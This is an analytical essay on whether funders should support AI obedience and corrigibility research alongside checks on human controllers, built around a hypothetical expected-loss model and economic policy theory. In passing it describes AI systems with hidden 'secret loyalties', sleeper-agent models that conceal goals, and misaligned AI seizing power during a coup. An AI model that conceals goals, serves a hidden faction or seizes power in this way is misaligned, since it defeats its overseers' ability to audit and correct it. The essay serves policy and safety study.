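# Funding AI Obedience Research Alongside Checks on the People Who Control AI

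## Why obedient AI worries some funders, and the choice they face

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and much of it tries to make them do what the people in charge of them want. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work largely because very capable systems might otherwise pursue their own aims and escape human control. But success also creates a danger, because a system that reliably follows orders will follow them for whoever is in command, and that may be a head of state or a company executive who wants to seize power. A funder who believes in both dangers has to decide what such research is worth, and whether to also fund efforts to restrain the people who give the orders.

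Obedience research is work to make an AI system reliably follow the intentions of its controller, meaning the person or group whose instructions the system ultimately follows. It includes training systems to follow instructions, as well as work on intent alignment and corrigibility. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its designer or user wants, and a corrigible system accepts correction, redirection or shutdown by its controllers.

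Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its payments, and the finance director tells it to clear the overdue invoices. An intent-aligned system does what she means, so it pays the suppliers rather than deleting the invoices. A corrigible system also stops and takes a new instruction if she spots a mistake and orders a halt. The director is not the system's controller if the chief executive, or the developer that trained the model, can overrule her. Now suppose the person at the top of that chain orders the system to move money into a private account and hide this from the auditors. A human bookkeeper might refuse, resign or call the police, but a system that is only intent-aligned and corrigible has no reason to do any of these.

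The worry about power is the same problem on the scale of a country. Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting control over others and no institution can reverse it. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far language models help users who seek to shift power, includes Stead and Hobbs's 2026 definition, which breaks extreme concentration into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. Some developers already have rules about this. Anthropic's policies, for example, forbid helping with the illegitimate concentration of power. But the developer writes such a policy and trains the model to follow it, so the rule restrains customers much more than it restrains the developer.

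### Misalignment and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the conflict as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities.

On the first side of the dilemma, the system is misaligned, meaning it has goals that its designers did not intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis, so a system able to dominate humanity would have a reason to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this argument credible but don't claim that it has been established. Critics have objected that seizing extreme power takes great effort and may serve most goals little better than moderate power would. They answer that a sufficiently superior system would need little effort, and that extreme power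 does help with goals that have no limits in time or space. Critics also object that real systems may run on a bundle of habits from training and never pursue one goal coherently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that any system that counts as AGI would be able to plan, and so would recognize that power is useful.

The other possibility is that the system is aligned and pursues what its designers want. If the system could dominate humanity, then so could they. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this outcome a misuse catastrophe. It seems to depend on alignment having worked, because nobody can carry out a long plan for dictatorship through a system that doesn't reliably follow the plan.

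They reject the conclusion that alignment is dangerous by definition. A system is always aligned with some group, and if that group includes every being with moral claims, nobody is left outside it for the system to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might have enough of it to avert a takeover but not enough to serve a usurper. Alignment could also provide little protection against takeover while making the system much easier to misuse. Whether alignment work raises the risk of misuse is therefore an empirical question about particular techniques.

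The danger of obedient AI depends largely on whether its alignment is static or dynamic. A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's goals now, whether or not the group's goals later change. It is dynamically aligned if the match persists as the group changes its mind, for example because the system aims to do whatever the group wants at the time. A payments system with a fixed aim of settling genuine debts would be statically aligned with an honest finance director. If she turned to fraud, it would be of little use to her, whereas a dynamically aligned system would help her. The drawback of static alignment is that people also change their minds for good reasons, and a system that cannot follow them drifts into misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training produces. Teaching a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems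 to them dynamic, while fitting it to one body of recorded preferences seems static.

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through a family of methods called learning from feedback. People, or another model working from written principles, judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the preferred kind of answer. Developers want the result to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty are as useful to a user with bad aims as to anyone else. Harmlessness is supposed to prevent misuse, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Whoever holds the model can also run the same procedure with different judgements. Bai and colleagues admitted in 2022 that constitutional AI, their version of the method with written principles, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

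In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity in a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty or power-seeking, then insert representations of that trait to strengthen or weaken it. The technique can therefore make a model more deceptive as well as more honest. It requires access to the model's internal activations. For closed models, only the designers currently have that access, which limits misuse by the public but not by the designers, who matter most for power concentration.

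Corrigibility is the most awkward case for safety researchers because the risk comes directly from the property they want. A very capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might defeat most attempts to misuse it, but a corrigible agent accepts new goals from outside, so anyone who gains control of it can repurpose it. Commercial demand also favors corrigible agents, since few customers want an assistant that resists them.

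Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research may escape the tradeoff. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, without addressing which goals the system has. They see no equally direct path from this work to a misuse catastrophe, and it could stop outsiders from hijacking a system through prompts. They also note that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system whose initial goals were badly chosen. The same stability would protect a controller who deliberately chose bad goals, so robustness seems to defend better against outsiders than against the people who control the system.

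A funder can draw only limited conclusions from this. The authors looked at a handful of techniques in a young field and call the matter "necessarily speculative". They ask how much each technique raises the risk of misuse but do not arrive at a figure. They also count as misuse both a terrorist getting help with a pathogen and a developer subjugating a country, and only the second is power concentration. They say the tradeoff is not a sufficient reason to give up on alignment. They do, however, make it hard to deny that the methods work regardless of who uses them.

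### Seizing power without helpers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assume less powerful AI in *AI-enabled coups*. They ask how one person or a small group could take over a country using AI that beats top human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

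Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always needed many people's cooperation. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, explains that officers in a military coup occupy key buildings and announce over the radio that they have won. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he describes this as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another, so a tenth of the army may be enough if it can convince the rest that everyone else has already gone along. The new rulers still need a functioning country afterwards. In Ghana, widespread discontent led a military regime to give way to a more democratic government.

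In an executive coup, which is slower, an elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains, as happened in Venezuela. The leader needs officials and supporters to carry out each step, and has to offer them an ideology or an excuse they can accept. Davidson adds that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal to it too, so a president would find it very hard to get their help in seizing power illegally. Mature democracies have held up well against military coups but less well against executive ones, and Davidson cites Hungary as a recent case of backsliding.

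AI weakens all of these restraints at once because it can replace the people whose refusal would matter. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. If robots and drones replace soldiers, their loyalties will be whatever someone programs into them. Davidson thinks current American law might well permit a fully robotic force that simply obeys the commander in chief, and training military AI to obey the law is the obvious countermeasure. Outside the army, loyal systems in government offices could run surveillance and propaganda without the scruples of civil servants. Strikes lose their force when machines can do the strikers' work, and a ruler could even use AI to replace the supporters who brought him to power.

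Another route is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated rules. The report identifies the heads of AI projects as the greatest concern here. A chief executive who has replaced most of the staff with loyal AI could order it to build the disposition into the next generation of systems. That generation would build it into its successors, until compromised systems reached the armed forces. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, as a proof of concept. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that secret loyalties in 10% of the machines would be enough, if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Audits might find such loyalties, though a project far ahead of its overseers could hide them well.

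The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people might have AI that nobody else can match, because frontier development costs so much, because a government has centralised it, or because self-improving AI has put one project far ahead of its rivals. They could use it to plan political strategy, find loopholes in the constitution, hack military systems, or design new weapons without human staff who might alert the public.

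These routes depend on obedience research to different degrees. An openly loyal robot army depends on it most, since a commander cannot stage a coup with robots that misread orders. Secret loyalty requires obedience that survives testing and retraining. Exclusive access depends mainly on who holds the models and the computers, although a plotter still gains little from systems that don't follow his instructions. A funder who attributes all of the coup risk to obedience research would therefore overstate how much risk the research adds.

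### How bad would it be?

When he announced the report, Davidson called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". This is his own judgement, and the claim about importance depends on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he labels as rough, Davidson (2025) argues that future AI may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would, since people fall far short of those standards and current models are on the whole patient and honest. That is a thin basis for such a large conclusion, because the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence of how an AI would act after taking over the world. In the LessWrong thread on the note, one commenter recalls that several people had considered the question earlier and decided that human takeover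 was probably better in expectation.

The comparison matters because a low enough estimate of the loss from human takeover can reverse the case for preventing coups. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* supposes that a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If a human takeover also ended the race that makes AI takeover likely, the loss would be a certain 10%, while the expected loss from leaving things alone would be about equal to the probability of AI takeover. Anyone who puts that probability above 10% should then welcome the human takeover, and preventing coups would do harm.

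The calculation assumes that a coup displaces AI takeovers and good outcomes in equal proportion. A reply in the same thread argues that coups mostly displace good outcomes, and a calculation that treats all rulers as equivalent does look fragile once the details are considered. A plotter has to trust the AI to seize power while few humans are left to watch it, which gives a misaligned system an ideal chance to keep the power for itself. If the system does hand power to the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Both sides accept that some measures against coups could make AI takeover more likely, so each measure needs checking on its own. Audits for hidden aims would help against both dangers.

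*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI might cause catastrophe, raises a different doubt by pointing out that concentrated power does not by itself amount to lasting disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is an opportunity for funders as well as an objection, since money can strengthen those means of correction.

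### What people conclude

People who control AI already use alignment methods to control information. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, matches the methods that shape a language model with cases of censorship and manipulation. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok, and its tone soon shifted.

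These cases involve steering what a model tells the public, which is far less serious than commanding an army, but they show that controllers use the tools when it suits them. They also suggest that funders could do little to prevent this kind of abuse by withholding money from obedience research. Ball and Hackemann rate controls applied while a model is running, such as hidden instructions placed ahead of the user's question, as easy to change and requiring little expertise. Cutting future grants would not remove those controls. Ball and Hackemann consider alignment research necessary and do not ask for it to stop. They want competition among models, better auditing, public education, and researchers who think about how others might use their work.

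Writers on AI safety forums have gone further. Some argue that intent alignment is the wrong goal, and that researchers should align AI with values a society has chosen democratically. They reason that if obedient AI comes first, the people who control it would have a strong incentive to obstruct systems aligned with the public's values, because those systems would reduce their power. Others would rather build "restrained" AI, which has modest goals such as curing a disease and never far-reaching ones such as maximising profit. A sceptic of that proposal raised the difficult question of whether one restrained system could write a plan for maximising profit and a second one carry it out.

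The most pessimistic of these writers describe alignment as a trap. They argue that human limits have always held dictators back, because subordinates were imperfectly loyal and nobody could process all the information a police state collects. Controllable AI removes those limits. Alignment also makes AI more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development. These writers suggest that researchers consider keeping safety advances private, as many already advise for work that makes AI more capable. A more moderate position is that no technical advance is safe in itself, and that researchers need to understand the society around them, including who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them.

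The usual answer is that the alternative is worse, because if nobody learns to control powerful AI, the AI accumulates the power instead. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a forum post, argues that if a system follows instructions and stops on command, its makers don't have to settle ethics before they switch it on, and they can correct a goal they specified badly. The post concedes that this makes struggles among humans worse, and expects that the most likely outcome is technical success with social failure. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that safe instruction-following tolerates more error than an attempt to instil long-term values that the AI will then pursue without limit.

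Spreading obedient AI widely would not obviously solve the problem either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world where many parties have AGI that follows their orders and can improve itself, and where whoever attacks first probably wins. I have found no one in this debate who describes a way to distribute obedient AI that would be safe without institutions around it.

### The funder's options

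None of these authors writes for a funder with a budget to divide. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung come closest when they say that a government that massively increased its funding for alignment research would face the tradeoff directly. But these authors' positions imply four things a funder could do.

The simplest option is to ignore the effect. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* says instruction-following is already the main target of alignment work, and companies have commercial reasons to pursue it, so one more grant may change little about what the people who control AI can make it do. But by the same reasoning, the grant would also do less good. Ignoring the effect works only for research that companies would neglect and that adds more to safety than to a usurper's power.

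Discounting means lowering the estimated value of obedience research to account for the harm it does by concentrating power. A project that looked worth funding may then no longer seem so. The size of the discount depends on how likely abuse is and on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover, and people disagree widely about that comparison. A discount also does nothing to restrain the people who control AI, and it leaves them with slightly less obedient machines and everyone with a somewhat higher risk of losing control. The field is small, at no more than 2% of AI publications by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's estimate.

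A funder could instead redirect the money to other technical work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest research on robustness and on AI control, which tries to keep a system from doing damage even if its goals are bad. They would like a research programme that lowers the risk of takeover without giving anyone fine-grained command over a system's behaviour. Nobody knows whether such a programme can succeed. AI control protects operators from their systems, and it would protect bad operators too.

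Pairing means funding obedience research in full while also paying for checks on controllers. A check is any institution or rule that can detect, expose, block or punish a controller's abuse of AI. The best argument for pairing in the literature is Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's observation that many social measures lower both risks at once. They name risk assessments by outsiders with thorough access to the systems, clear liability for harm, and rules that make providers of computing power find out who their customers are. They think such measures work better against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover, because no institution could contain a sufficiently powerful hostile system once it is loose, whereas a human plotter still depends on access, resources and secrecy. They consider this a "defeasible but substantive" reason to favour social measures over narrow technical ones. Their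 argument supports paying for checks, but whether the obedience budget should stay whole depends on what the checks cost and how often they would work.

Checks can also fail in ways that research grants do not. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* describes a cynical version of prevention, in which leaders respond to the risk by appointing their own allies to supervise the AI laboratories. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They expect some to be harder to remove, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. They want all the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

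## When paying for a check beats cutting the research

A funder choosing between discounting the research and pairing it with a check needs to know how much the research strengthens a usurper, how much of that effect the check would undo, and what the check costs. A small model illustrates how these quantities combine, but its numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### The model

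Suppose only two things can go badly wrong. With probability m, AI systems take over. If they don't, a person or small group uses AI to seize power with probability p, unless a check prevents it. The check stops a share c of these seizures. This share is the blocking rate, and it allows for the chance that the check is out of action when it is needed. If the two disasters are equally bad and each counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is

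L = m + (1 − m) × p × (1 − c)

The term (1 − m) appears because people can seize power only in a world that AI systems have not already taken over.

Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 20%, the risk of people seizing power if AI doesn't is 5%, and there is no check. The expected loss is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.240. Obedience research then lowers the takeover risk to 15%, but more obedient systems are also more useful to plotters, so the seizure risk rises to 8%. The expected loss is now 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.08, or 0.218. The research lowered the loss by 0.022, so it was worth doing.

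A funder who forgot about the plotters would have assumed that p would stay at 5% and expected the loss to fall to 0.1925, a gain of 0.0475. The actual gain is about 46% of that, so the right discount on the funder's estimate is about 54%.

If a check blocks half of all seizures, the loss is 0.220 without the research and 0.184 with it, so the research now reduces the loss by 0.036. Had p stayed at 5%, the reduction would have been 0.04875, so the right discount is about 26%.

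| | No check | Check that blocks half |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the research | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Loss with the research | 0.218 | 0.184 |
| Gain from the research | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| Right discount | 54% | 26% |

The check has halved the discount. Even a check that blocked 90% of seizures would leave a discount of about 5%, and only a perfect one would remove it. A funder who pays for both the check and the research should therefore still apply the lower discount when comparing obedience research with other uses of the money. If the research still comes out ahead, it makes sense to fund it in full.

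A discount helps a funder rank projects, but it is not in itself a reason to leave money unspent. If the funder in the example halved the research budget and didn't spend the savings, and the effects of the research also halved, the takeover risk would be 17.5%, p would be 6.5%, and the loss would rise from 0.218 to 0.229. Even a project with a 54% discount is better than doing nothing, so cutting it makes sense only if something better is available.

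### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. In the example, the research alone lowers the loss by 0.022 and the check alone lowers it by 0.020. Together they lower it by 0.056, which is 0.014 more than the sum, so the research and the check are complements.

The extra benefit arises because the research raises the overall chance of a human seizure, (1 − m) × p, from 4% to 6.8%, and the check stops half of the additional 2.8 points. Most of the rise occurs because obedient systems help plotters. But even if p stayed at 5%, the overall chance would rise slightly, to 4.25%, because fewer AI takeovers would leave people in charge more often, when some of them could seize power.

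The two purchases can become substitutes if the check also lowers the risk of AI takeover, as the alignment audits proposed in *AI-enabled coups* might. For example, an audit might block half of human seizures and also cut the takeover risk by a third, whatever its level. Alone, this audit would lower the loss by 0.085, and the research alone would still lower it by 0.022. Together they would lower it by 0.104, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, 0.107.

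There is still reason to fund both, because the research adds 0.019 on top of the audit. The audit is also worth far more than a check that restrains only people. But a funder with little money should look for checks like the audit first, even though they make the research slightly less valuable.

### When the research does harm

So far the research has been worth funding even without a check, but that changes if it helps plotters enough. Without a check, the research does net harm once it raises p above about 10.6%, because the added risk of humans seizing power then outweighs the five-point fall in takeover risk. With a check that blocks half of seizures, p can rise to about 16.5% before the research does net harm.

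If p rises to 12%, for instance, the research on its own raises the loss from 0.240 to 0.252. The right discount is then more than 100%, so a funder should refuse the research even if it costs nothing. With the check in place, the research lowers the loss from 0.220 to 0.201. A funder who expects such a large rise in p should fund the research only alongside the check.

There is very little evidence about the true value of p. The description of a podcast interview with Davidson, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives a 10% likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. This is a rough guess about a fixed period, and the description does not state the assumptions about progress in alignment behind it. If p were 10% after the research had its effect, the research would lower the loss by only 0.005 without a check. Whether the research lowered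 or raised the loss would then depend on differences much smaller than anyone can estimate.

### Moving money within a fixed budget

The comparison so far makes pairing look too good, because it adds a check without taking the money from anywhere. Suppose the budget is fixed and the funder moves half of it from research to a check. If the effects of research scale linearly with spending, the takeover risk is 17.5% and p is 6.5%. The loss is then 0.175 + 0.825 × 0.065 × (1 − c), which is lower than the 0.218 from spending everything on research only if the blocking rate c is above about 20%.

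A blocking rate of 20% is harder to reach than it may sound, because the rate has to include the times when the check isn't working. A check that blocks half of attempts when it works, but works only a quarter of the time, has a blocking rate of 12.5%. Moving half of the budget to it would raise the loss to 0.222. If it worked half of the time, its blocking rate would be 25%, slightly above the 20% needed.

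The price of the check matters a great deal:

| Share of the research budget moved to the check | Takeover risk | Risk of a human seizure before the check | Blocking rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 7.7% | 3% |
| 25% | 16.25% | 7.25% | 9% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 5% | 55% |

Moving a tenth of the money raises the takeover risk by half a point but also lowers p a little, so the check only has to make up for a small net loss. The unreliable check, with a rate of 12.5%, would be worth funding if it cost a quarter of the budget but not if it cost half. At the other end of the table, a funder who gives up all research needs a check that blocks more than half of all seizures.

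These thresholds assume linear scaling, which is probably wrong. Funders usually pay for the best projects first. If the first half of the budget bought 70% of the effects, moving the other half would require a blocking rate of only about 11%. But some research is useless below a certain scale, and halving its budget could lose nearly all of its benefit.

### If one disaster is worse than the other

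In the model, a human seizure and an AI takeover are equally bad, which many people would dispute. If a human seizure is instead w times as bad as an AI takeover, the expected loss becomes m + w × (1 − m) × p × (1 − c). Since w and (1 − c) appear only as a product, a check that blocks half of seizures has the same effect on the discount as learning that seizures are half as bad.

One commenter in the earlier debate supposed that human takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value. With w at 0.1, the research lowers the loss by 0.047 without any check, and the right discount is only about 5%. Moving half of the budget to a check would be a mistake even if the check were perfect, and a check that cost a tenth of the budget would have to block about 72% of seizures to be worth buying. A perfect check would justify half of the budget only if a human seizure were at least 37% as bad as an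 AI takeover.

Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argues instead that a human seizure of power could be the worse outcome. If a seizure were twice as bad as an AI takeover, obedience research without a check would raise the loss from 0.280 to 0.286. A check that blocks half of seizures would turn this harm into a gain of 0.022. Without a check, the research does net harm once a seizure is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a takeover. People who worry most about human tyranny therefore have the strongest reason both to distrust unchecked obedience research and to pay for checks.

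The order of the two disasters also matters when one loses more than the other. The formula assumes that people seize power only where AI takeover has been avoided, so every human seizure replaces a good outcome. But a coup might lower the risk of AI takeover by ending the race, as one participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thinks. If coups come first and rule out AI takeover completely, blocking a coup exposes the world to the takeover risk again. When the two disasters are equally bad, the order makes no difference, because the algebra reduces to the same formula. But when a human seizure loses only a tenth of the future's value and the takeover risk is 15%, blocking the coup does harm.

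That conclusion depends on a coup doing little harm and being effective at preventing AI takeover. A funder who doubts either claim can keep the simpler formula, but the case for checks is weaker for anyone who thinks human rule by force would be mostly harmless in the long run.

### If things fail together

A blocking rate of 50% is an average, and it overstates the value of a check that tends to fail when people are most likely to attempt a seizure. For example, calm times and a crisis might be equally likely, with p at 2% in calm times and 14% in a crisis. The check might block 80% of seizures in calm times but only 20% in a crisis, perhaps because the leader has declared an emergency and sent the inspectors home. On average, p is still 8% and the check still blocks 50%. But most seizures happen in a crisis, so the check stops only 27.5% of seizures overall. With the research, the loss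 is 0.199 instead of 0.184. A funder therefore needs to estimate how well the check would work during an attempt.

Funding several checks helps less if they share a weakness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe defence in depth, in which many independent measures reduce the risk even though none is reliable alone. Two independent checks that each block 30% of seizures together block 51%. If both rely on the same regulator and fail whenever it does, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 30%.

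AI takeover and a human seizure of power may also share causes. A reckless race between AI projects, for example, could make both more likely. The worlds that research saves from AI takeover would then be more prone to coups than other worlds. If the chance of a human seizure of power were 20% in the rescued worlds and 5% elsewhere, p would rise to about 5.9%, even if the research gave plotters no technical help.

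This effect is real but probably small. To account for the whole rise from 5% to 8%, more than half of the rescued worlds would have to end with a human seizing power. Anyone who expects a rise that large must therefore think that better obedience directly helps usurpers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some influential alignment techniques probably do make catastrophic misuse more likely, but they don't estimate by how much.

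### If laboratories replace the money

AI companies might pay for obedience research themselves if other funders cut it, because they have commercial reasons to want obedient systems. As commenters on AI safety forums point out, businesses won't buy office agents that leak personal data or fake their test results. Company funding would weaken the case for cutting research, which assumes that less money means less research.

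If companies replace 80% of any money the funder withholds, withdrawing the whole grant cuts research by only a fifth. The takeover risk is then 16%, p is 7.4%, and the loss is 0.222. Withdrawing the grant to keep AI out of the hands of usurpers barely changes what they can do with it. But the grant wasn't doing much good either, since it lowered the loss by only 0.004, not by 0.022 as it had seemed to.

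Replacement therefore weakens the case for both cutting and funding the research, but strengthens the case for moving money to a check. If the funder moves half of the budget and companies replace 80% of that money, research falls by only a tenth, and the blocking rate the check needs drops from about 20% to 3%. But the funder's money also adds little to the check if a government was going to pay for it anyway.

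If a funder cuts research, companies will probably replace the funding for some kinds more than others. They have good reasons to pay for research that makes systems follow instructions, but weaker reasons to pay for research on understanding a model's internal workings or catching a system that is secretly pursuing its own aims. Some forum commenters also worry that safety research would be among the first things cut if investors lost interest. A funder should therefore estimate separately, for each kind of research, how much of the lost funding others would replace.

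Companies might also replace the lost grants by funding worse research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that companies may align systems to users even if this compromises measures against misuse or misalignment. If company-funded work raised p to 8%, as before, but lowered the takeover risk only to 17%, the loss would be 0.236. Nearly all of the benefit would be gone, but plotters would have the same help. Withdrawing grants is one of the worst options for a funder whose grants buy a better mix of research than companies would choose.

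### Tinbergen's rule

Economists have long studied what to do when one policy affects two goals. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen starts with the desired effects and solves for the policy, whereas economists normally start with a policy and work out its effects.

This led to what *The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) calls Tinbergen's golden rule. A policymaker can reach a set of fixed targets if there are as many independent instruments as independent targets. An instrument is anything the policymaker can adjust, such as a tax rate, and instruments are independent if they have separate effects.

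A funder with two targets cannot always meet both by adjusting obedience research alone. Suppose it wants to lower the takeover risk to 15% without letting the overall chance of a human seizure of power rise above its original 4%. Full funding meets the first target but raises the chance of a seizure to 6.8%. Half funding misses both, with a takeover risk of 17.5% and a seizure risk of 5.4%. Full funding plus a check that blocks about 41% of seizures meets both. Discounting cannot do this, because it only changes how much obedience research the funder supports.

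Tinbergen's rule therefore favours pairing, provided the second instrument is separate from the first. *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* (Tobin, 1990) gives an example where this condition fails. Governments have two standard tools for managing short-run demand, monetary and fiscal policy, and two usual goals, full employment and stable prices. But both tools affect the two goals in much the same way, so having both doesn't help. A funder would face the same problem if the supposed check were more research that also made systems more obedient to whoever controls them.

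Tobin also advises policymakers to spread their effort across several instruments when they are unsure what those instruments do, as investors do with shares. Funders know very little about how well any check on the people who control AI would work, so his advice is a reason to support more than one. That reason is weaker if the checks would fail together.

Discounting still has a use under this rule. As Acocella and colleagues explain, the economist Henri Theil replaced Tinbergen's fixed targets with a single measure of loss for the policymaker to minimize. There is then a best policy even when instruments are scarce. The model above has this form. If there is no workable check to pay for, the best the funder can do is use a discount to choose the right amount of research.

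Both approaches originally assumed that the economy doesn't react to the policymaker. Robert Lucas criticized this assumption in 1976, arguing that people anticipate policies and change their behaviour. Plotters would do the same. A leader who knows that inspectors look for secret loyalties will hide them better or try to replace the inspectors, so the relevant blocking rate is the one after plotters have adapted.

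Later work on policy as a contest between several players also helps explain what happens when laboratories replace a funder's money. Acocella and colleagues describe two players who want different values for the same variable. If only one has enough independent instruments to reach all of its own targets, the other's policy has no effect on that variable. An AI company that wants a certain amount of instruction-following research, and can afford it, is in much the same position as the stronger player, so the funder's grants change who pays for the research but not how much is done. Real companies don't have such complete control, but the comparison suggests that a funder will have more influence over things the companies are not already steering.

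### Fixing the problem at its source

The targeting principle, which is to fix a problem at its source, bears even more directly on the funder's choice. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati introduced it in a 1963 article with Ramaswami, according to Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati*. *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati 1969) extends it to many kinds of distortion, meaning anything that keeps an economy from its best outcome. When a factory's output harms or helps others in ways its owners ignore, the best response is a tax or subsidy on production. A tariff can help too, but less, because it also distorts what people buy. A tax on consumption does not help at all.

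In the funder's case, the harm comes from a controller who abuses power, and the research only makes the abuse easier. A check acts on the controller, while cutting the research also gives up protection against AI takeover. The principle therefore supports funding the research together with checks. Under the same principle, discounting the research is still better than ignoring the problem, just as a tariff may be better than no policy.

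In *Should We Tax Trade?*, Costinot and Werning (2026) compare using trade policy for such purposes to "acupuncture with a fork" when needles are available. In their formula, the right tariff depends on the harm that remains after any direct tax, multiplied by how much imports affect the harmful activity. If the direct tax fully covers the harm, the tariff should be zero.

The discount to the value of the research works the same way in the model. It equals the rise in human seizures that the research causes, multiplied by the share of seizures that the check misses. If the check blocks a share c of seizures, the discount is 0.85 × 0.03 × (1 − c). That is 0.0255 with no check, half as much with a check that blocks half of seizures, and zero only with a check that blocks all of them.

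Governments rarely have precisely targeted tools either. Costinot and Werning consider a government that wants to reduce inequality but can use only an income tax, which cannot distinguish between workers who earn the same in different industries. A tariff then becomes useful again, though perhaps only slightly. Using existing estimates of how Chinese imports affected American wages, they calculate that the best tariff on Chinese goods for reducing inequality would be 0.07%. The discount on research that remains after pairing it with a check could be similarly trivial, but only if the check is very good or the research helps usurpers very little. In the model, a check that blocks half of seizures still leaves a discount of 26%.

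However, the discount should be larger for research that would spread to controllers beyond the reach of any check. Costinot and Werning note that a country cannot tax emissions abroad, so trade policy may be its most direct tool against them. A funder may be in the same position with a foreign government that would copy published alignment methods and that no auditor or court could restrain. The funder's only options may then be to support different research or to limit publication.

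Bhagwati's work also contains a close parallel to research that does net harm. In 1958 he showed that economic growth can make a country poorer, a result known as immiserizing growth. A growing country may push down the price of its exports relative to its imports, and lose more from this than it gained by growing. This happens because growth increases the loss from a distortion that already existed. With the right policy in place before and after, growth cannot leave the country worse off. Similarly, progress in alignment can leave the world worse off if controllers are unrestrained, and the remedy is to restrain them. An imperfect check only raises the level of p at which the harm begins.

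### When one condition cannot be met

The targeting principle is most useful when the direct remedy is available. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a more discouraging result, the general theorem of the second best. An ideal economy meets several conditions, such as every price equalling the cost of making one more unit. They showed that if something prevents one condition from being met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even where it is still possible. Until then, economists had tended to assume that fixing any one part of an economy would be an improvement, whatever the state of the rest.

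The theorem was about markets, but *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* notes that people widely apply it to the question of which institutions and policies best put moral principles into practice.

Making AI as obedient as possible might be right in a world with trustworthy controllers, but it doesn't follow that more obedience is better when nobody can restrain the controllers. In the example with p at 12%, more obedience is worse. For the funder, this undermines a simple argument for full funding and supports discounting.

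But the second-best theorem applies equally to an imperfect check. Bhagwati proves the related result that reducing one distortion may not improve matters while another remains. A check on human controllers could make AI takeover more likely, for instance by slowing a careful AI project while a careless rival catches up. In the model with the research funded, a check that blocks half of seizures is not worth having, even for free, if it raises the takeover risk from 15% to about 18.5% or more. So the theorem supports neither side in general. The funder has to estimate the combined effect of the research and the check, rather than assume that both are still desirable when only part of the ideal is achievable.

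### Changing the order of progress

Differential technology development is an approach from the study of dangerous technologies that Nick Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and funders, including philanthropic ones, influence the order in which technologies arrive. They could delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up those that reduce it, as governments have done by promoting low-emission energy. The paper mentions AI as a promising area for this approach.

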